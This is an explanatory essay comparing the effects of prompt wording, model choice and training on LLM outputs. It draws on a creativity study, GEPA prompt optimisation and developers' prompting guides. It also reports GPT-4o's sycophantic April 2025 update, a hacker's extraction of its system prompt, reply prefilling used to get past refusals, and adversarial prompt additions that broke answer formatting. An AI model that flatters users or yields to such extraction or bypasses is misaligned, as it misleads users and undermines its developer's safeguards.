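In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several with public weights. One of the ten prompts was a plain request. Five used well-known techniques, such as giving an example or telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The other four made minor changes, such as adding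 spelling errors. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, for 12,000 responses in all.

An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each response. They also counted the ideas. They then treated each response's score Y as a sum of five terms:

Y = μ + a + b + c + e.

Here μ is the overall average, a is the effect of the model, b is the effect of the prompt, c is the extra effect of combining that particular model and prompt, and e is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair. In an invented example, the overall average is 3.5, the model usually scores 0.3 above it, and the prompt usually adds 0.2. If this pair averages 0.1 less than those effects would give together, and this run is 0.05 above the pair's average, the score is 3.95.

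The prompt's share of the variation is the variance of b divided by the total variance of a, b, c and e. The table shows all four shares in percent. The 10.8 is 100 minus the sum of the other three published figures in its column.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.1 | 10.8 |
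| Repeated runs of the same pair | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The choice of prompt affected the originality of ideas nearly as much as the choice of model did. It had little effect on the number of ideas, but no prompt asked for a particular number. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave more than 150 ideas on average, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 13.7. A request for exactly ten would probably have removed most of that difference. When one prompt gave a precise instruction not to use titles or colons, 99.99 percent of the ideas contained no colon.

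Neither the single example, about using a bottle to store and dispense yarn, nor asking the models to think step by step significantly improved originality. The "most creative person" prompt did, as did a prompt with hints about where to look for ideas and one that warned against generic answers. These results fit the many cases where examples add little to a clear request, although one fairly modest example is a weak test of few-shot prompting.

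### Why the shares would differ in another study

Four of the ten prompts were minor variations that scored about the same as the plain request. Scores would have varied more across a set with fewer near-copies. The prompt accounted for 36 percent of the variance in originality. With everything else the same, that share would have been 53 percent if the variance between prompts had been twice as large, and 22 percent if it had been half as large.

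Haase and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 35.8 to 37.1 percent for this share, which makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. They calculated the interval by resampling the responses within each pair of model and prompt, which leaves out the uncertainty from having tried only ten prompts. If the effects of all possible prompts were normally distributed, a sample of ten would give a range of roughly 21 to 66 percent, even with the other three variances held fixed.

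The model's share of the variation also depends on which prompts are tested. With the "most creative person" prompt, the variance between models was 0.112, about three times the 0.037 for the plain request, so a study that used only the plain request would have found the models much more alike. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt but as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second.

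The model's 40.9 percent also can't be read as the share due to training, because the models differ in size and design as well as in pre-training and post-training, and Haase and colleagues left each one on its developer's default settings. The closest they came to a controlled comparison was between two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. The version that reasons before answering gave fewer ideas on average (30.1, compared with 48.3 for the other) but scored 0.12 points higher for originality. They did not test any model alongside its base version, so their figures can't show how much of the difference between models comes from post-training.

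Finally, all the prompts were versions of one request, for a list of things to do with a plastic bottle. If half of them had been requests for a French translation instead, the prompt would have accounted for nearly all the variation in the content of the answers. The shares therefore describe only how much the wording of that one request matters.

### A task where neither choice had much effect on average

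Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, did a similar calculation and got very different shares. They had 16 models rate seven aspects of the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools, using several kinds of prompt. They compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, after adjusting for prior achievement and other differences between pupils. They then divided up the squared gap between the rating and this measure of learning.

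The choice of model accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in this error and the choice of prompt for about 2 percent. The prompt figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 58 percent. The combination of model, aspect of teaching and transcript accounted for much more, at 19 percent, as did the combination of model, prompt and transcript, at 14 percent. Another 24 percent came from random noise or from all four factors together.

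Although the average effect was small, changing the prompt often changed the error on individual transcripts. It helped on some and hurt on others, so no prompt was reliably better. Neither chain-of-thought prompts nor reasoning models brought a measurable improvement.

Another difference is that Haase and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, while Hardy and Kim measured how far the answers were from an outside standard. A prompt can change many ratings without bringing them closer to that standard. A transcript may also contain too little information about what pupils will learn for any prompt to help much, and the measure of learning is noisy.

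### Improving a prompt automatically

Both studies used prompts that people had written in advance. A search for the best prompt gives a better idea of how far a prompt can move a model. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared such a search with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Their method, also called GEPA, leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the instructions:

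1. Run the system on three training problems with the current prompt.
2. Show a language model the attempts, the scores and written feedback on what went wrong, and ask it for a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same three problems. If it scores higher, keep it and test it on a larger validation set.
4. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation problem, favouring prompts that lead on many.

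The last step keeps the search from getting stuck on a single early success. A prompt that is mediocre on average may contain a good idea for one kind of problem, and later revisions can build on that idea.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives the model several attempts at a problem and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores out of 100. Answering a HotpotQA question takes information from several Wikipedia articles. In HoVer, the system has to find the articles needed to check a claim. PUPA tests whether the system can get help from an outside model without revealing private information, and IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions, such as mentioning a word at least three times. The last two tasks are sets of mathematics problems.

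| Task | Starting prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised the average score by 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning. It used about a sixth as many attempts as reinforcement learning on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 attempts GEPA made before it found its best prompt. Running GEPA on all six tasks with another model, GPT-4.1 mini, cost $86.

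The largest gains came where the starting prompt left out the most. For HotpotQA, the system searches once, summarises the results, then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that query only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version included the facts that the first search had used the original question, that the new query should find what was still missing, and that repeating the question would not help. It also described common cases, such as a summary that gives the population of a parish when the question is about the wider region. Qwen3-8B could presumably write such queries already, but the starting prompt did not include the query's purpose.

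Mathematics problems state the whole task, so better instructions had less to add. Reinforcement learning scored 6 points higher on AIME. The difference is only 9 of the test's 150 attempts, but it fits the idea that skill at hard problems comes more from practice than from instructions.

GEPA had one advantage in the comparison, because it received written feedback on each attempt, such as which articles it had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA also seems small for 24,000 attempts, and a longer or better-tuned run might have done more. In most of the tests, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but the researchers found a similar gap on a version of HoVer when they trained the whole model.

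Both methods also started from a model that already had extensive post-training, so the results compare a better prompt with a little more training, not with post-training as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's success partly to recent models' improved ability to follow instructions and reflect on their own outputs, so post-training may have increased what a written prompt can do.

### Instructions against examples in the search

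Agrawal and colleagues also tested MIPROv2, an earlier method that searches for good instructions and few-shot examples together, and a version of it that searches only for instructions. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1 mini.

| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, instructions and examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
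| PUPA | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

Including examples raised the average by 1.5 points, but the whole gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 20 points. Across the other five tasks, the version with examples scored 2.2 points lower on average. MIPROv2's instructions alone had not raised the score on HotpotQA, so the examples probably conveyed what the instructions had left out. GEPA's instructions scored 11 points higher there than MIPROv2 with examples.

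GEPA still used solved cases. It had 150 training problems for HotpotQA, and its feedback came from comparing attempts with known answers. During the search, a language model turned these cases into general rules, with a few illustrations. The finished prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, so much of their content was information about the tasks rather than tricks that suited one model.

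Later uses of GEPA had more modest results. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied it to a hand-refined prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. GEPA added 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another while making the prompt about 4.5 times as long. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA scored close to the unmodified model on a varied set of reasoning problems. Large gains seem to require a poor starting prompt and a task with regularities that a few paragraphs can describe.

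Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that lowered the score. When they inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into a prompt for AIME problems, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent. When the researchers read the responses, they found that most ended with the words "final answer" in angle brackets, copied from the formatting instruction, instead of a number. The model may have solved many of the problems without reporting the answers, so the drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability, but it shows how much a few irrelevant sentences could still change the model's output.

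### What developers advise

Developers' prompting guides are based on much more use than any published study covers, though they are not experiments. Anthropic's advice on examples has become more restrained. In its 2024 guide, Anthropic called examples a "secret weapon", recommended three to five of them, and added "More examples = better performance, especially for complex tasks."

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, in the version available in late 2026, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and no longer includes that claim. It recommends a few well-made examples, chiefly to control format, tone and structure, though Anthropic still expects them to improve accuracy. It advises varying the examples enough that the model doesn't pick up accidental patterns. For reasoning, Anthropic prefers a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" to a detailed plan written by a person. It also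 recommends worked examples that show a problem, a method and an answer, because they influence how Claude approaches similar problems. This view of examples is more favourable than the drop in o1-preview's medical scores would suggest.

OpenAI has long recommended starting with a zero-shot prompt, which contains no examples, then trying few-shot, and training the model further only if neither works. That order makes sense for any model, since it starts with the option that takes the least work. OpenAI gave a different reason for leaving out examples at first with reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini. In guidance that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it said these models often don't need examples to produce good results.

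OpenAI's guides from 2026 extend this advice from examples to prompts in general. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting with the smallest prompt that does what the product requires, instead of carrying over every instruction written for an older model. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says older prompts often prescribe each step because earlier models needed more help, but doing so now can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. Some researchers have given a similar explanation for why worked examples hurt reasoning models.

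OpenAI has published figures for only one of these recommendations, the use of leaner system prompts. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in internal tests of coding agents, scores improved by roughly 10 to 15 percent with leaner prompts, while token use fell by 41 to 66 percent and cost by 33 to 67 percent. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to OpenAI's documentation, dates the GPT-5.6 prompting guidance to 9 July 2026.

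OpenAI uses these figures to support its advice to remove repeated instructions and examples and to simplify tool descriptions. It gives no separate result for each change, so the figures don't isolate the effect of examples. It describes the ranges as directional and tells developers to test changes on their own tasks. It also recommends keeping any example that expresses a product requirement or corrects a measured fault. A developer who needs invoices in an unusual layout, for instance, would still have good reason to include an example of that layout.

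Prompts still change how deployed models behave, even though they have become shorter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers ready-made instructions for changing behaviour such as stopping to ask for confirmation when the model could continue. These instructions are rules, without solved examples. OpenAI also suggests reconsidering old instructions to "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is already more concise by default. Anthropic gives similar advice about the earlier models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which responded more strongly to system prompts than their predecessors. Emphatic commands once needed to get a model to use a tool could make these models use it too often.

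Some behaviour persists despite instructions. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning first when the effort setting was medium or higher. Anthropic advises developers to lower that setting instead. Companies have also withdrawn some methods of control. Developers could once write the first words of Claude's reply and have the model continue from there, as they might with a base model, and some did this to get around unnecessary refusals. Anthropic stopped supporting this from Claude 4.6 onwards. This limit is a rule about which requests the company accepts, and it would apply even if the model could still continue such text.

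### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt. Willison, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". A leaked copy of the earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as a conversation went on. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing the prompt (Fortune,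 2025).

On 28 April, three days after the release, OpenAI began replacing the updated model with an earlier version.

The two steps could fix different things. Changing the system prompt could remove an instruction that encouraged the model to mirror its users and add one that discouraged flattery. This was quick because it required no training, but it left the updated model's weights unchanged. If training had made flattery more likely, that tendency would remain, and the new instruction would have to counteract it in every conversation. Context distillation could have trained the effect of a better prompt into the weights, but it would have reduced flattery only as much as the prompt did.

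Restoring the earlier model could undo whatever the update's training had changed, including changes no one had identified, but it would also have removed any improvements. It could not correct a badly worded system prompt, so the earlier model might still have flattered users if OpenAI had kept the original instruction.

OpenAI later restored the earlier model, which suggests that the new system prompt was not enough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also blamed training. He told Fortune that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted, since sycophancy went against its published guidelines. However, the two changes came so close together that outsiders can't tell how much each one helped. To find out, OpenAI would have to test both versions of the model with both system prompts. If the updated model flattered users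 no more than the earlier one did under the revised prompt, the original instruction was probably the main cause, but if most of the flattery remained, training probably was.

Neither step could stop a later update from having the same fault if OpenAI kept the same training methods. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that GPT-4o had already had five major updates in ChatGPT. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would revise both its core training techniques and its system prompts.
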